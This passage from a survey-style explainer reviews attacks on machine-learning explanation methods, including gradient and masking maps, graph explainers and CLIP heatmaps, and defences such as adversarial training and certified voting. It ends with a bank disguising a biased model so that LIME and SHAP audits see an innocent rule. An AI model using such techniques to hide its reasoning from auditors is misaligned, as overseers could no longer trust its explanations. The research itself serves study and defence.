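D measures how far apart two explanations are, and ε caps the change to any one pixel. The attack takes up to 300 small steps, each of which shifts every pixel in the direction that increases D, then brings any pixel that exceeds the cap back within it. It keeps the image with the largest D among those that f still classifies as before. Ghorbani and colleagues tried three versions of D. One lowers the scores of the pixels that ranked highest at the start, one moves the centre of the highlighted area as far as possible, and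 one concentrates the scores in a region the attacker chose.

In a ReLU network, the gradient is constant within each region, so its own slope is zero there and gives the search no direction. Ghorbani and colleagues therefore replaced ReLU with softplus, a smooth curve of nearly the same shape, during the search. They then ran the finished images through the original network, and the attacks still worked.

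The attacks were tested on 512 ImageNet photographs and three explainers that are not learned: the plain gradient, integrated gradients, and DeepLIFT, which compares a network's activations with those for a reference image. The predicted class never changed. In a photograph of a trailer truck, changing pixel values by at most 8 on the 0-to-255 scale moved the highlighted area from the truck to a cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to attack.

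The size of the effect depends a good deal on how it is measured. Random noise that raised or lowered every pixel's value by 8 left less than 30 per cent of the 1,000 top-scoring pixels in the top 1,000, so a low overlap is weak evidence of an attack. Ghorbani and colleagues found that a shift in the map's centre best matched what people would see as a different explanation, and random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps.

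The same weakness affects explanations that point to training examples. Influence functions estimate which training images most affected a prediction. Ghorbani and colleagues attacked them on a classifier that separates roses from sunflowers, and on average only two of the five most influential images stayed in the top five. For one sunflower, the most influential images changed from sunflowers and yellow petals to pink and red roses, even though the classifier became more confident that the image showed a sunflower.

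An attacker can also choose the false explanation exactly. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖g(f, x′) − m‖² + γ ‖f(x′) − f(x)‖²

where m is any map the attacker likes and γ sets how strictly the output must stay put. They made a photograph of a dog produce the explanation of a cat, and another image produce a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They ran the attack on 100 images for each of six explainers, with a few thousand steps per image. Every classification stayed the same, and the typical change in the network's outputs was around a thousandth. One of the six, Pattern Attribution, has a learned component: it multiplies the network's weights by patterns fitted to data. The other five work by formula.

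Whether these explanations are false is debatable. Ghorbani and colleagues say that the gradient is correct at both inputs, because it measures the network's sensitivity at each and that sensitivity has changed. The reader's mistake is to treat the gradient as a stable reason for the decision. A doctor who sees two indistinguishable scans with the same diagnosis will expect the same evidence in both.

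### Why a small step can turn the gradient

Dombrowski and colleagues explain the effect with geometry. The inputs that give the same output form a surface, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to it. A small move along the surface barely changes the gradient's direction where the surface is nearly flat, but can change it a lot where the surface bends sharply. For max(x₁, x₂), the points with output 1.00 form two straight lines that meet in a corner at (1, 1), and the move from (1.00, 0.99) to (0.99, 1.00) goes round that corner.

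Their theorem turns this into a limit. For two nearby points p and q on the surface, with h the gradient scaled to length one,

‖h(p) − h(q)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, q) ≤ β × C × d(p, q)

Here d(p, q) is the distance along the surface, λ is the surface's greatest curvature in the neighbourhood, and C depends on the network's weights. The theorem assumes softplus units, whose gentle bend sharpens towards ReLU's kink as β increases.

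In the two-input model, replacing ReLU with softplus changes the gradient's value for x₁ to 1 / (1 + exp(−β(x₁ − x₂))). Between the two points, this value drops from 0.99995 to 0.00005 if β is 1,000, but only from 0.5025 to 0.4975 if β is 1. As a defence, Dombrowski and colleagues computed the explanation from a smoothed copy of the network.

The theorem gives only an upper bound on how much the gradient can change, so it can't show that a particular network is easy to attack. It also covers only the gradient method, while the attack worked on all six methods. Dombrowski and colleagues call curvature "one important culprit", which seems about right.

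Another cause is the large number of inputs. Ghorbani and colleagues analysed the simplest model in which the attack can work, a weighted sum passed through a curve. If the attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the relative change in the gradient is proportional to ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If the weights are all the same size and their squares add up to 1, this sum is the square root of the number of inputs, which is 2 for a form with four entries and about 388 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. In their experiments, the small CIFAR-10 images were indeed more resistant to the attack than the larger ImageNet ones.

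In this simplest model, the shift that changes the gradient most also changes the prediction most, so the attacker can't easily change one without the other. This is easier in larger networks. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that most disturbed the explanation was roughly at right angles to the direction that most disturbed the prediction.

### When the explainer is a network of its own

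The bank's credit model is linear, so altering the form cannot change its gradient. A trained explainer can introduce a weakness that the model does not have.

Suppose the bank trains a network g to predict SHAP values, and its training data happen to contain only applicants whose postcode default rate equals 4 plus two-thirds of the amount by which their income falls short of 40. The right score for postcode is −3 × (default rate − 4), which for these applicants equals −2 × (40 − income). So g could compute the postcode's score from income alone and be right about everyone in the training data. If it does, it will also be right about the applicant whom the bank refused. She earns 34 and lives in an 8 per cent postcode, which fits the pattern, and g correctly gives her postcode −12. Now a broker changes the income on her form to 40. Her score rises from 40 to 43, and the bank still refuses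 her. Her postcode still lowers her score by 12 points, but g now outputs 0 for it.

This explanation is wrong, whereas both gradients of max(x₁, x₂) were right. Training makes g agree with f on the training data, but g may do anything elsewhere. The problem with ReLU also disappears because the map is now a network's output, so an attacker who has g's parameters can follow the map's gradient.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire*, carried out the main experiment on such an explainer. Their attack, ADV², does what a dishonest broker would want: it changes the decision and leaves the reasons looking normal. Given an image x, a wrong class c and a target map m, it looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

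−log f_c(x′) + λ ‖g(f, x′) − m‖²

subject to |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

where f_c is the probability that the classifier gives to class c. The first term is small when the classifier is confidently wrong. The second is small when the map matches m, which is normally the map of the untouched image. The number λ sets the balance. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the attacker has full access to both f and g, including their parameters.

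They attacked four types of explainer, and each needed its own adjustments:

- GRAD is the plain gradient. The attack needed a smooth stand-in for ReLU, as in the earlier work.
- CAM combines the classifier's last layer of image features, using the weights that lead from them to the predicted class. It requires no separate explainer network.
- RTS is the masking network of Dabkowski and Gal, and the only amortised explainer of the four. Matching its final map often failed, so Zhang and colleagues added a term that also steers the output of its encoder, the part that first digests the image.
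- MASK searches for a new mask for each image, by finding a small area whose removal lowers the classifier's confidence. It is learned only in the way LIME is. The attacker has to predict where that search will end, so the attack alternates between updating the mask and updating the image.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on two classifiers, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-169, using 1,000 ImageNet photographs that the classifier had labelled correctly. They trained a separate masking network for DenseNet. For every combination of classifier and explainer, the attack pushed at least 96 per cent of the images into a randomly chosen wrong class, and the rate was 100 per cent for every explainer except MASK. The classifiers' average confidence in the wrong answer was at least 0.98.

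Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between two maps by dividing the area that both highlight by the area that at least one highlights, so identical maps score 1. On ResNet, the masking network's map for the attacked image overlapped its map for the original by 0.93, so someone inspecting it would have seen almost no sign of the attack. An ordinary attack, which targets only the classifier, left an overlap of 0.29. For MASK, the figures were 0.65 and 0.21, respectively.

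The overlap scores of 0.93 and 0.65 don't show that trained explainers are easier to attack. The masking network's maps are already close to black and white, whereas Zhang and colleagues had to apply a cut-off to the others before measuring the overlap. Pixels near the cut-off can fall on either side and lower the score. Comparing the attack with an ordinary attack on the same method is sounder.

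That ordinary attack targeted only the classifier, yet it also changed the masking network's map a lot, even though the masking network does not use the classifier once trained. One likely reason is that the masking network takes a class as well as an image, so a wrong class produces a different map. Another is that its encoder is itself a ResNet trained on ImageNet, so image changes that cause the classifier to err may well disturb the encoder too.

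Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on a skin-cancer classifier that had won a 2018 competition. The maps for the attacked images overlapped the original maps by more than 0.62 for all four explainers. A dermatologist could therefore see a wrong diagnosis next to a map that looks normal.

### Is a gap between prediction and explanation to blame?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the attack's success to what they call the prediction-interpretation gap, meaning that an explainer captures only part of what the classifier does, so an attacker can change either the prediction or the explanation while holding the other fixed. To test this, they chose wrong classes and target maps at random, each map a rectangle or circle somewhere on the image. If the explanation followed closely from the prediction, the attack should be able to reach few of these combinations. It still changed the class in at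 least 99 per cent of cases. The table shows the average difference per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, between the map of the attacked image and two others.

| Explainer | Learned? | Difference from the attacker's random patch | Difference from the original map |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | No | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| CAM | No separate explainer | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| MASK | Fitted afresh to each image | 0.15 | 0.42 |
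| RTS (masking network) | Yes, amortised | 0.07 | 0.49 |

The attacker closely controlled the maps from three of the four explainers. GRAD's maps moved less and had the lowest overlap scores in the main experiment. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because changing a prediction relies heavily on the gradient, so it is hard to do while keeping the gradient intact. In a further test, they took the target map from an image of a third class, and the attack again worked every time.

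These results confirm that the gap exists, but this is close to restating that the attack works. Transfer between explainers tells us more about the cause. If each explainer captures a different aspect of the classifier, an image built to keep one map intact should fail to protect the others, and it mostly did. Images made to fool the masking network changed its own map by 0.01 on average. They changed the MASK map by 0.20 and the CAM map by 0.17, compared with 0.28 and 0.22 for an ordinary attack. The other maps were therefore slightly protected, but far from enough to hide the attack from someone who ran a second explainer. As further support, when Zhang and colleagues retrained the masking network on attacked images, the attack could no longer reproduce the original map.

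For some explainers, the gap can only be so wide. The scores from integrated gradients must add up to the difference in output between the input and the reference. Zhang and colleagues used the original image as the reference for the attacked one and showed that the absolute scores must then total at least as much as the change in the prediction. For example, raising a class's probability from 0.05 to 0.95 requires absolute scores totalling at least 0.9. But if that total is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in a photograph, each score is about 0.000006, which is too small to see. The proof also applies only to scores computed with this substitute reference, so it doesn't cover the difference between the two maps that a user would compare.

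In *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification*, Boopathy, Liu and colleagues (2020) argued that earlier attacks seemed to leave explanations unchanged partly because researchers used poor measures of the difference between explanation maps. They showed in theory that, with a proper measure, it is hard to change the prediction without changing the explanation, and their experiments on three image collections supported this. This is a real objection to the broad claim that any explainer can be made to disagree with its model. It probably applies much less to a masking network, because nothing in the design of such a network makes its scores add up to the classifier's output.

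### Two edges in a molecule

Some models take graphs as input, such as molecules (atoms joined by bonds) or social networks (people joined to their contacts). An explainer for a graph neural network usually returns the few edges, or links, that it scores as most important for the prediction. An attacker has to add or delete whole edges, because they can't change an edge slightly as they can a pixel.

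*Graph Neural Network Explanations are Fragile* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2024) sets strict conditions on this attack. The attacker may not delete any edge from the original explanation, since that would make the attack trivial. The prediction must stay correct, and the altered graph must have nearly the same pattern of connections as the original. The attacker knows the original explanation and the objective that the explainer minimises, but not the explainer's parameters. In the stronger of the paper's two attacks, the attacker approximates how the explainer computes its scores and chooses the edges that would most reduce the scores of the original explanation.

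The clearest results come from MUTAG, a collection of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. The test graphs had 97 edges on average, and the attacker could change two. The table gives the share of edges in the original explanation that were missing from it after the attack.

| Explainer | Learned? | Did the attack target it? | After the attack | After random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
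| GSAT | Yes, a trained network | Yes | 69.9% | 26.1% |
| PGExplainer | Yes, amortised | Yes | 64.8% | 44.7% |
| GNNExplainer | Fitted afresh to each graph | Yes | 64.8% | 34.6% |
| SA | No, uses the gradient | No | 53.5% | 17.7% |
| GEM | Yes, a trained generator | No | 39.5% | 11.4% |
| CAM | No separate explainer | No | 37.5% | 18.5% |
| GraphSVX | A surrogate fitted to each input | No | 34.5% | 14.9% |

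On an artificial graph, the same altered edges that fooled the targeted explainers replaced 49.7 per cent of GraphSVX's explanation, against 18.5 per cent for random changes. This seems to contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding because the two attacks had different aims. Keeping a map intact on a second explainer means producing one particular map on an explainer the attack was not designed to fool. Li and colleagues counted any disruption as success, which carries over more easily.

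Changing two edges is not always enough. On a large network of Amazon purchases, where the graphs averaged about 126,000 edges, an attacker allowed to change ten removed between 32 and 42 per cent of the explanation. The attack also depends on knowing the explainer's objective. When Li and colleagues had to guess it, the share of PGExplainer's explanation that dropped out on MUTAG fell from 64.8 to 49.0 per cent, barely above the 44.7 per cent from random changes. PGExplainer seems unstable enough on MUTAG to mislead people even without an attacker.

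None of these figures measures faithfulness. Adding an edge might in principle lead the model to rely on different edges, but the original edges all remain and the prediction is the same. Li and colleagues point out that, in a social network, a reviewer could suspect ordinary users because a malicious one had added them as contacts.

### Attacks since 2025

Most of the attacks above need a good deal of inside knowledge, but the attack in *EXIAA* (Pesce, Wei and Mengaldo, 2025) needs only the predictions and explanations that a service returns. It changes the input in a single step. Suppose the classifier labels a picture "dog" and ranks "cat" second. The attacker finds a picture that the classifier very confidently labels "cat", requests its explanation, and faintly blends the cat picture's highest-scoring pixels into the dog picture.

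Pesce and colleagues measured the total change in the scores as a percentage of the original scores, and compared it with the change caused by Gaussian noise. They tested two classifiers with DeepLIFT SHAP, which approximates Shapley values. When they blended in 10 per cent of the cat's positive-scoring features at a weight of 3 per cent, the explanation for a vision transformer changed by 71.9 per cent, compared with 31.5 per cent for noise. The classifier's confidence in its answer shifted by about one percentage point. For ResNet-18, an older design, the same setting changed the explanation by 37.6 per cent, barely more than the 35.4 per cent for noise. With only 1 per cent of the features, noise changed the explanation more than the attack did.

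Pesce and colleagues present earlier attacks as dependent on access to the model, but Baniecki and Biecek had already listed some in 2023 that were not. EXIAA's contribution is that it needs no search. It is designed to disrupt explanations, so it can't produce a specific false explanation chosen by the attacker. It was tested only on explainers that use a formula rather than training. The method could in principle be applied to a trained explainer, since the attacker only needs to see the explainer's output, but whether it would work is unknown.

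*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) describes a targeted attack on CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image. CLIP's heatmaps come from comparing each patch of the image with the text. In one photograph, the heatmap moved from the bench to the background while the prediction stayed "bench". On ImageNet, the most highlighted patches before and after the attack overlapped by 0.45 to 0.55, depending on the version of CLIP, and no probability changed by more than 0.004. On another collection, Flickr30k, the overlap was between 0.73 and 0.87, so most of the heatmap stayed the same. Babadi and Karimipour write that the attack needs no access to the model's parameters, but it follows the model's gradients, which an attacker can compute because CLIP's weights are public.

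In sound, a change is small if people can't hear it. In *The Perceived Fragility of Explanations in Audio Models*, Kitłowski, Wiącek and Modrzejewski (2026) attacked the explanations of detectors of AI-generated songs. Loud sounds hide quieter ones at similar frequencies, so they computed how loud added noise could be at each frequency in each recording before a listener would notice. They then searched for noise that minimises the sum of three terms: the similarity between the old and new explanations, a penalty for noise above the hearing threshold, and a penalty for changing the detector's verdict.

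Kitłowski and colleagues tested 100 recordings, three detectors and two explainers, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation, which both work by formula. On a standard measure of sound quality that runs up to 4.5, the altered recordings scored between 3.8 and 4.4, compared with about 2.8 for an attack that didn't take hearing into account. Dense rock and electronic music was easier to attack than sparse classical pieces because it hides noise better. The claim that the changes are inaudible rests on these automatic measures, as they report no listening test. They also compare the detectors by rank, which shows which one was most fragile but not how badly any of them did. They conclude that attention-based detectors are easier to steer, but the most fragile detector and the most resistant one both use attention, so the architecture can't fully explain the difference.

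An attacker can adjust thousands of numbers in a picture or a song, but only a few in a loan application. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (2019) raises this as a practical obstacle, because the smallest possible change to a feature that is either present or absent is to switch it, and someone may notice. This makes an attack harder to hide, but similar inputs can still get very different explanations. *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks* (2018) searched COMPAS, a set of criminal-justice records used to predict reoffending, for pairs of similar people whose explanations differed as much as possible. It found such pairs for LIME, for SHAP and for a network trained to output its own explanations. Both members of each pair were real people from the test data, and a form that matches a real person's would not look odd to a reviewer.

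## Can explanations be made to withstand altered inputs?

A defence can aim for predictions that resist attack, explanations that resist attack, or explanations that are faithful to the model. A system can achieve one or two of these without achieving the others, so it helps to consider each aim separately when judging a defence.

For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) from the previous section has very robust predictions, because changing each input by at most 0.01 changes the output by at most 0.01. Its gradient is also faithful, but a change that small can still move all the credit from one input to the other.

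By contrast, an explainer that attributes every refusal to debt would get a perfect score on a test that measured only how much explanations change under attack, even though its explanations are worthless.

Some defences have an objective that rewards this. Robust attribution regularisation (RAR), a training method from 2019, adds a penalty to the usual loss. In the general form used by Hahnemann and colleagues, the penalty is

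λ × d(g(f, x), g(f, x′))

where x′ is the attacked version of x and d measures the difference between two explanations. As they point out, a model that gets the same explanation for every input reduces the penalty to zero.

### Training the model on attacked inputs

Adversarial training is the standard way to protect predictions. The developer attacks the model during training, gives the attacked inputs their correct labels and trains on them. This is a nested optimisation:

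minimise over θ the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct label and L for the loss. The inner step finds the change δ to each input that increases the loss most, and the outer step adjusts θ to reduce the loss on the changed inputs. The two steps alternate, so each new attack is computed against the updated model.

To protect explanations as well, Hahnemann and colleagues use a different loss for each step. The attacker minimises

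(1 − γ) × prediction loss + γ × explanation loss

where each loss is small when the attacker gets the result they want, and γ sets the balance. In the simplest version, the defender then minimises

L(θ, x′, y) + λ × d(g(f_θ, x′), g(f_old, x))

where f_old is the model before the defence. The second term compares the attacked image's map with the map that the old model gave for the clean image, so a constant explanation no longer scores well.

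Nine defences were tested on CIFAR-10 photographs. PGD-AT, TRADES and MART are established forms of ordinary adversarial training, which considers only predictions. Three others, marked with an X, extend these to consider explanations as well. The last three, RAR, ATEX and CRC, are earlier methods for protecting explanations. ATEX and CRC also train on altered images, but not on worst-case ones. CRC, for instance, alters images at random.

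The attacks covered every combination in Noppel's scheme except explanation-only. The prediction-preserving and dual attacks each had two versions, one meant to forge a particular map, a square, and one meant to push the map as far as possible from the original.

A weak attack can make any defence look good. When Hahnemann and colleagues just pushed an undefended model away from the right class, the prediction loss outweighed the explanation loss, and they forged the square for only 22.6 per cent of images. Aiming for the most probable wrong class raised this to 99.3 per cent. They used this stronger attack, allowed it 500 steps per image and retuned it for each defended model. Seven people judged sample maps, and their answers were used to set the cut-off for a successful forgery.

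The table gives results for the two attacks that forge a square. The explanation-aware methods have two clean accuracies (accuracy on unaltered images) because Hahnemann and colleagues trained a separate model against each attack.

| Defence | Clean accuracy (prediction-preserving) | Squares forged | Clean accuracy (dual) | Accuracy under dual attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9% | 99.8% | 91.9% | 0.0% |
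| PGD-AT | 76.1% | 0.3% | 76.1% | 35.1% |
| TRADES | 79.8% | 0.3% | 79.8% | 31.5% |
| MART | 74.6% | 0.1% | 74.6% | 38.0% |
| X-PGD-AT | 71.0% | 99.9% | 77.8% | 26.0% |
| X-TRADES | 88.1% | 0.2% | 81.4% | 29.2% |
| X-MART | 83.5% | 69.2% | 80.4% | 29.5% |
| RAR | 87.1% | 98.3% | 82.1% | 28.5% |
| ATEX | 87.8% | 30.8% | 87.8% | 3.7% |
| CRC | 77.2% | 38.4% | 77.2% | 1.3% |

Ordinary adversarial training stopped almost every forgery, although it does not take explanations into account. Most of the defences designed to protect explanations did much worse. X-TRADES was an exception, which the overall verdict somewhat obscures. Against the prediction-preserving attack, it matched the ordinary methods, and its clean accuracy was at least eight percentage points higher. But that model had not learned to protect its predictions, and its accuracy under the dual attack was only 3 per cent.

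Otherwise the protection carried over well to forgeries the models had not been trained against, which matters because a defender rarely knows what the attacker wants. When explanation-aware models were trained against maps that highlighted the left half of the image, at most 1 per cent of attempts to highlight the right half succeeded. The ordinary methods had trained only against attacks on predictions.

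The predictions remained much easier to attack than the maps. This is a serious problem with the explanation-preserving attack, in which the attacker wants a wrong answer with a normal-looking explanation, because a stable explanation helps the attacker. The attack cut MART's accuracy from 74.6 to 38.0 per cent, while the maps changed by an average squared difference of only 0.017. By comparison, an attacker trying to distort an undefended model's maps could change them by more than 0.3.

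Hahnemann and colleagues report that existing techniques lower clean accuracy by 5 to 22 percentage points. The three ordinary methods lowered it by 12 to 17 points. The explanation-aware versions also took about six times as long to train, at roughly 600 seconds per pass through the data instead of 95, because forging an explanation takes many more steps than changing a prediction and the defender has to do it for every training image.

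They don't know why the ordinary methods work so well. Adversarial training may flatten the sharp bends that Dombrowski and colleagues blamed for fragile explanations. The set-up may also have favoured the ordinary methods, which updated the model after every 128 images, while the extensions updated it after every 1,000. With 40,000 training images, the ordinary methods made about 313 updates per pass and the extensions made 40.

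The experiments also don't measure faithfulness. Hahnemann and colleagues checked how much each defence changed the maps of clean images from those of the old model, which would reveal a defence that gave every image the same map. But retraining changes the model, and if the new model relies on different features, its maps should differ too.

The study's main limitation for learned explainers is that it tested only Grad-CAM, which has no trained parameters of its own. Grad-CAM highlights areas where the network's last convolutional layer is active, weighting that layer's channels by their gradients, so a more robust network can make Grad-CAM more robust too. A separately trained explainer can have faults that the model doesn't share. For example, g misread the form that the broker had altered, and adversarial training on f could not have fixed that error.

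### Training the explainer on attacked inputs

Zhang and colleagues trained the explainer instead. Their method, adversarial interpretation distillation, alternates between two objectives for Dabkowski and Gal's masking network. One is the network's usual objective. The other is to minimise

−‖g(x) − g(A(x))‖₁

where A(x) is the image after their ADV² attack, which changes the prediction and keeps the map. The minus sign means that the network does best when the two maps differ as much as possible. RAR rewards the opposite. The difference makes sense because ADV² has changed the classifier's answer, so a map that stays the same conceals the attack.

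As mentioned earlier, this retraining stopped ADV² from reproducing the original maps. It barely changed the maps for unaltered images. Zhang and colleagues also added random noise to images, at levels that made the classifier misclassify 3 or 30 per cent of the test set. On the misclassified images, the retrained network's maps changed much more than the ordinary network's. The retrained network had therefore become more sensitive to the classifier's errors in general, not only to those that ADV² causes.

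A map can change under attack without being correct. The objective rewards any difference, so a network could satisfy it by detecting the attack's faint noise and scrambling its output. The scrambled map would be a useful warning, but it wouldn't show what led the classifier to the wrong answer. The reader also sees only the attacked image's map and has to notice that it looks odd without the original map for comparison.

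The method also does not address an attacker who changes the explanation while keeping the prediction the same. Rewarding large changes in the map could make that attack easier. An objective that handles both attacks would have to keep the map steady when the prediction stays the same and change it when the prediction changes.

### Averaging several explainers

A simpler defence changes neither network. Baniecki and Biecek describe Rieger and Hansen's proposal to average the scores from several explanation methods. Suppose three explainers each give the applicant's postcode −12, and an attacker changes one of these scores to 0. The average is then −8, which still makes postcode the main reason. With ten explainers, only one of them attacked, it would be −10.8. In Rieger and Hansen's example, an attacker forged the map from one gradient-based method, but the average of three other methods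 changed much less.

Averaging explainers works because the attacker targets only one of them. An attacker who knows the whole set can treat the average as a single explainer and follow its gradient, or add a separate loss term for each member. Zhang and colleagues recognised this problem and left it for later work. The attacker's aim also matters. An attack that disrupts one explainer's map is more likely to carry over to other explainers than an attack that preserves it, and averaging several disrupted maps does not improve them.

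The bank could also pick an explainer at random for each letter, so that the attacker wouldn't know in advance which one would be chosen. But the attacker could prepare for all of them.

Explainers often disagree about unaltered inputs too. Zhang and colleagues count this as an obstacle because it makes it hard to know how to combine the explanations or when a disagreement signals an attack. Agreement can also mislead, because ten copies of g trained on the same applicants could all make the same mistake, and averaging their explanations would preserve it.

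### Certificates for graph explanations

A defence that stops today's attacks may fail against a better one, as happened with V-InfoR, an earlier defence for graph explainers. In *Provably Robust Explainable Graph Neural Networks against Graph Perturbation Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2025) let an attacker change two edges per graph, and 48 to 84 per cent of the edges in V-InfoR's explanations changed, depending on the dataset.

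A certificate avoids this arms race by proving that no change within a stated limit can alter an output by more than a stated amount. Li and colleagues' method, XGNNCert, provides one for graph explanations. It takes an existing classifier and explainer and has them vote on many versions of the graph:

1. A hash function, which is a fixed rule that turns text into a number, assigns every possible edge to one of T groups. The group depends only on the labels of the two nodes that the edge joins. By default, T is 70.
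2. XGNNCert builds one subgraph for each group, starting with the real edges in that group. These are too few to explain much, so it adds every possible edge from 30 per cent of the other groups, whether or not those edges exist in the graph.
3. The classifier labels each subgraph, and the most common label becomes the prediction.
4. The explainer scores the edges in each subgraph that voted for the winning label. Every edge in the top 30 per cent of a subgraph gets a vote, and the k real edges with the most votes form the explanation.

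The filler edges in step 2 don't depend on the input graph, so an attacker can't affect them. Adding or deleting an edge therefore alters only the subgraph built for that edge's group, so an attacker who changes M edges alters at most M of the 70 subgraphs.

Each altered subgraph can take one vote away from a leader and give one to a rival, which narrows the lead by two. Leaving aside ties, a leader is safe as long as

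leader's votes − rival's votes > 2M

Suppose 60 subgraphs yield the label "mutagenic" for a molecule and 10 yield "harmless". The lead is 50, so the prediction is safe against 24 changes.

The explanation needs a separate calculation. Suppose it consists of three edges with 18, 15 and 10 votes. The strongest real edge outside it has 7 votes, and the strongest new edges the attacker could add have 6 and 5, from their appearances as filler. To push one edge out of the explanation, the strongest of these outside edges has to overtake the edge with 10 votes. To push out two, the second-strongest also has to overtake the edge with 15 votes, and so on.

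| Original edges sure to remain | Lead that the attacker must overcome | Changes it survives |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 10 − 7 = 3 | 1 |
| At least two | 15 − 6 = 9 | 4 |
| At least one | 18 − 5 = 13 | 6 |

XGNNCert's theorem uses the smaller of the two limits, so its guarantee covers both the prediction and the stated number of edges. In this example, the explanation's limit is always the smaller one.

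On artificial graphs containing a known house-shaped pattern, XGNNCert guaranteed that its explanation would keep at least two of the five correct edges against an average of 6.2 changes. This guarantee is modest, because the attacker could choose the other three edges. Actual attacks did less damage than the guarantee allows. The two-edge attack that defeated V-InfoR changed at most 7.4 per cent of XGNNCert's explanations.

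Li and colleagues' study, unlike the Grad-CAM study, covers learned explainers. Its proof applies to any explainer that scores edges, and its experiments included PGExplainer and GSAT, both trained networks. They left out GNNExplainer because its explanations vary too much from one run to the next.

They describe the explanations as about as accurate as before, which is fair for the house-shaped patterns, where the share of correct edges fell from 74.0 to 72.5 per cent with PGExplainer. The drop was larger on two real-world datasets, from 55.2 to 46.8 per cent and from 53.1 to 37.3 per cent. Using 50 subgraphs instead of 70 recovers some of this accuracy but generally gives weaker certificates. Without the filler, only 4 to 10 per cent of the edges in the explanations were correct, and the certified number of changes fell to zero.

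The method also requires running the explainer 70 times, and the filler grows with the square of the number of nodes. A graph with 1,000 nodes has almost 500,000 possible edges, so each subgraph would contain about 150,000 filler edges.

The theorem assumes that the attacker adds no nodes, such as fake accounts in a social network, and deletes no edge from the original explanation. It also doesn't show that the original explanation was faithful, because an explainer that selected the same wrong edges in every subgraph would still receive a large certificate.

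### Certificates based on hidden features

Another kind of guarantee ties the explanation to the prediction. For text, Baniecki and Biecek describe explanations made of the smallest set of words that settles the prediction, so no permitted change to the other words can alter it. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) proves a guarantee for attributions that depends on how the model responds when features are hidden.

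The model has to be Lipschitz with respect to masking, meaning that hiding or revealing one feature can change its output by only a limited amount. Suppose each such change can shift each class's probability by at most 0.05, and the leading class is ahead by 0.5. Hiding or revealing one feature can then narrow the gap by at most 0.1, so doing this to any four features leaves the prediction unchanged.

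Ordinary networks don't have such a limit, so Xue and colleagues developed a smoothing method that produces a model with one. The method works with any classifier and any attribution method, and they obtained useful guarantees for LIME and SHAP on image and language models.

The guarantee would cover a bank's decisions only if the bank made them with the smoothed model. It also applies only when features are hidden, not when their values are changed. If a broker changes an income from 34 to 40, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the explainer would give the altered form the same attribution.

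### Explanations built into the classifier

If attacks exploit a gap between the model and its explainer, combining the two might help. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) combines them in XSEC, a classifier for tasks such as detecting malware and phishing websites.

XSEC learns a set of masks that each select a few features. For each mask, it also learns a prototype, which is a typical pattern for one class. It compares the selected features of a new input with each prototype and predicts the class from the similarity scores alone. The explanation is the sum of the masks of the best-matching prototypes for that class, weighted by their scores.

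Shreekumar and colleagues attacked XSEC and LIME on phishing data, using a version of Dombrowski and colleagues' attack designed to change the explanation without changing the prediction. They measured the cosine similarity between the explanations before and after the attack, where 1 means the scores have the same proportions and 0 means they have nothing in common. The similarity was 0.754 for XSEC and 0.131 for LIME. The prediction stayed the same for at least 99.5 per cent of inputs with both methods.

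The gap is large, but some of it probably doesn't reflect resistance to attacks. LIME samples randomly, and on the same data, two runs without any attack shared only 56 per cent of their top ten features. XSEC builds every explanation from the same fixed masks with positive weights, so even its explanations of unrelated websites may look fairly similar. Comparing those explanations would have given a useful baseline. Shreekumar and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't establish robustness against attacks adapted to XSEC.

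XSEC's reported "stability" score is also perfect, but the score measures only whether the same input gets the same explanation every time, so the bank's "always debt" explainer would get a perfect score too.

XSEC's predictions are still vulnerable. The strongest attack tested changed 52 per cent of them, compared with 84 per cent for ProtoPNet, another prototype-based classifier. XSEC was also slightly less accurate on the phishing data than an ordinary network, scoring 93.9 per cent compared with 96.1 per cent. A bank would have to replace f to use XSEC.

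The design may be more useful against an attacker who wants to change the prediction but keep the explanation. When XSEC's prediction changes, its explanation switches to the new class's masks, and training discourages masks from selecting the same features. That should make the original explanation hard to preserve, but Shreekumar and colleagues didn't test this attack.

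## How can a model's owner hide what the model relies on?

A loan broker can alter one applicant's form, but the bank chooses the model, the explainer, the explainer's settings and the reference data. It can also try combinations in private until the letters look the way it wants. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call such a setting adversarial, because the bank gains nothing from an explanation that helps an applicant contest its decision. When developers debug their own model, by contrast, everyone wants the most informative explanation.

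The bank could write a false letter, but a regulator might then run LIME or SHAP on the model and get a different explanation. A more careful bank would arrange for these standard tools, run correctly, to produce the false explanation.

### One rule for applicants and another for explainers

LIME and SHAP both query the model with artificial inputs, and many of these look nothing like real ones. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, built a model that exploits this. It contains a biased rule f, an innocent rule ψ and a detector that chooses between them:

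e(x) = f(x) if x looks like a real person's record

e(x) = ψ(x) if x looks artificial

To build the detector, the owner takes real records, alters copies of them as the explainer would, and trains an ordinary classifier to tell the two apart.

Suppose the bank keeps its usual formula for real applicants and uses this one for artificial inputs:

ψ(x) = 82 + 0.5 × income − 1.6 × debt + 1 × years in job

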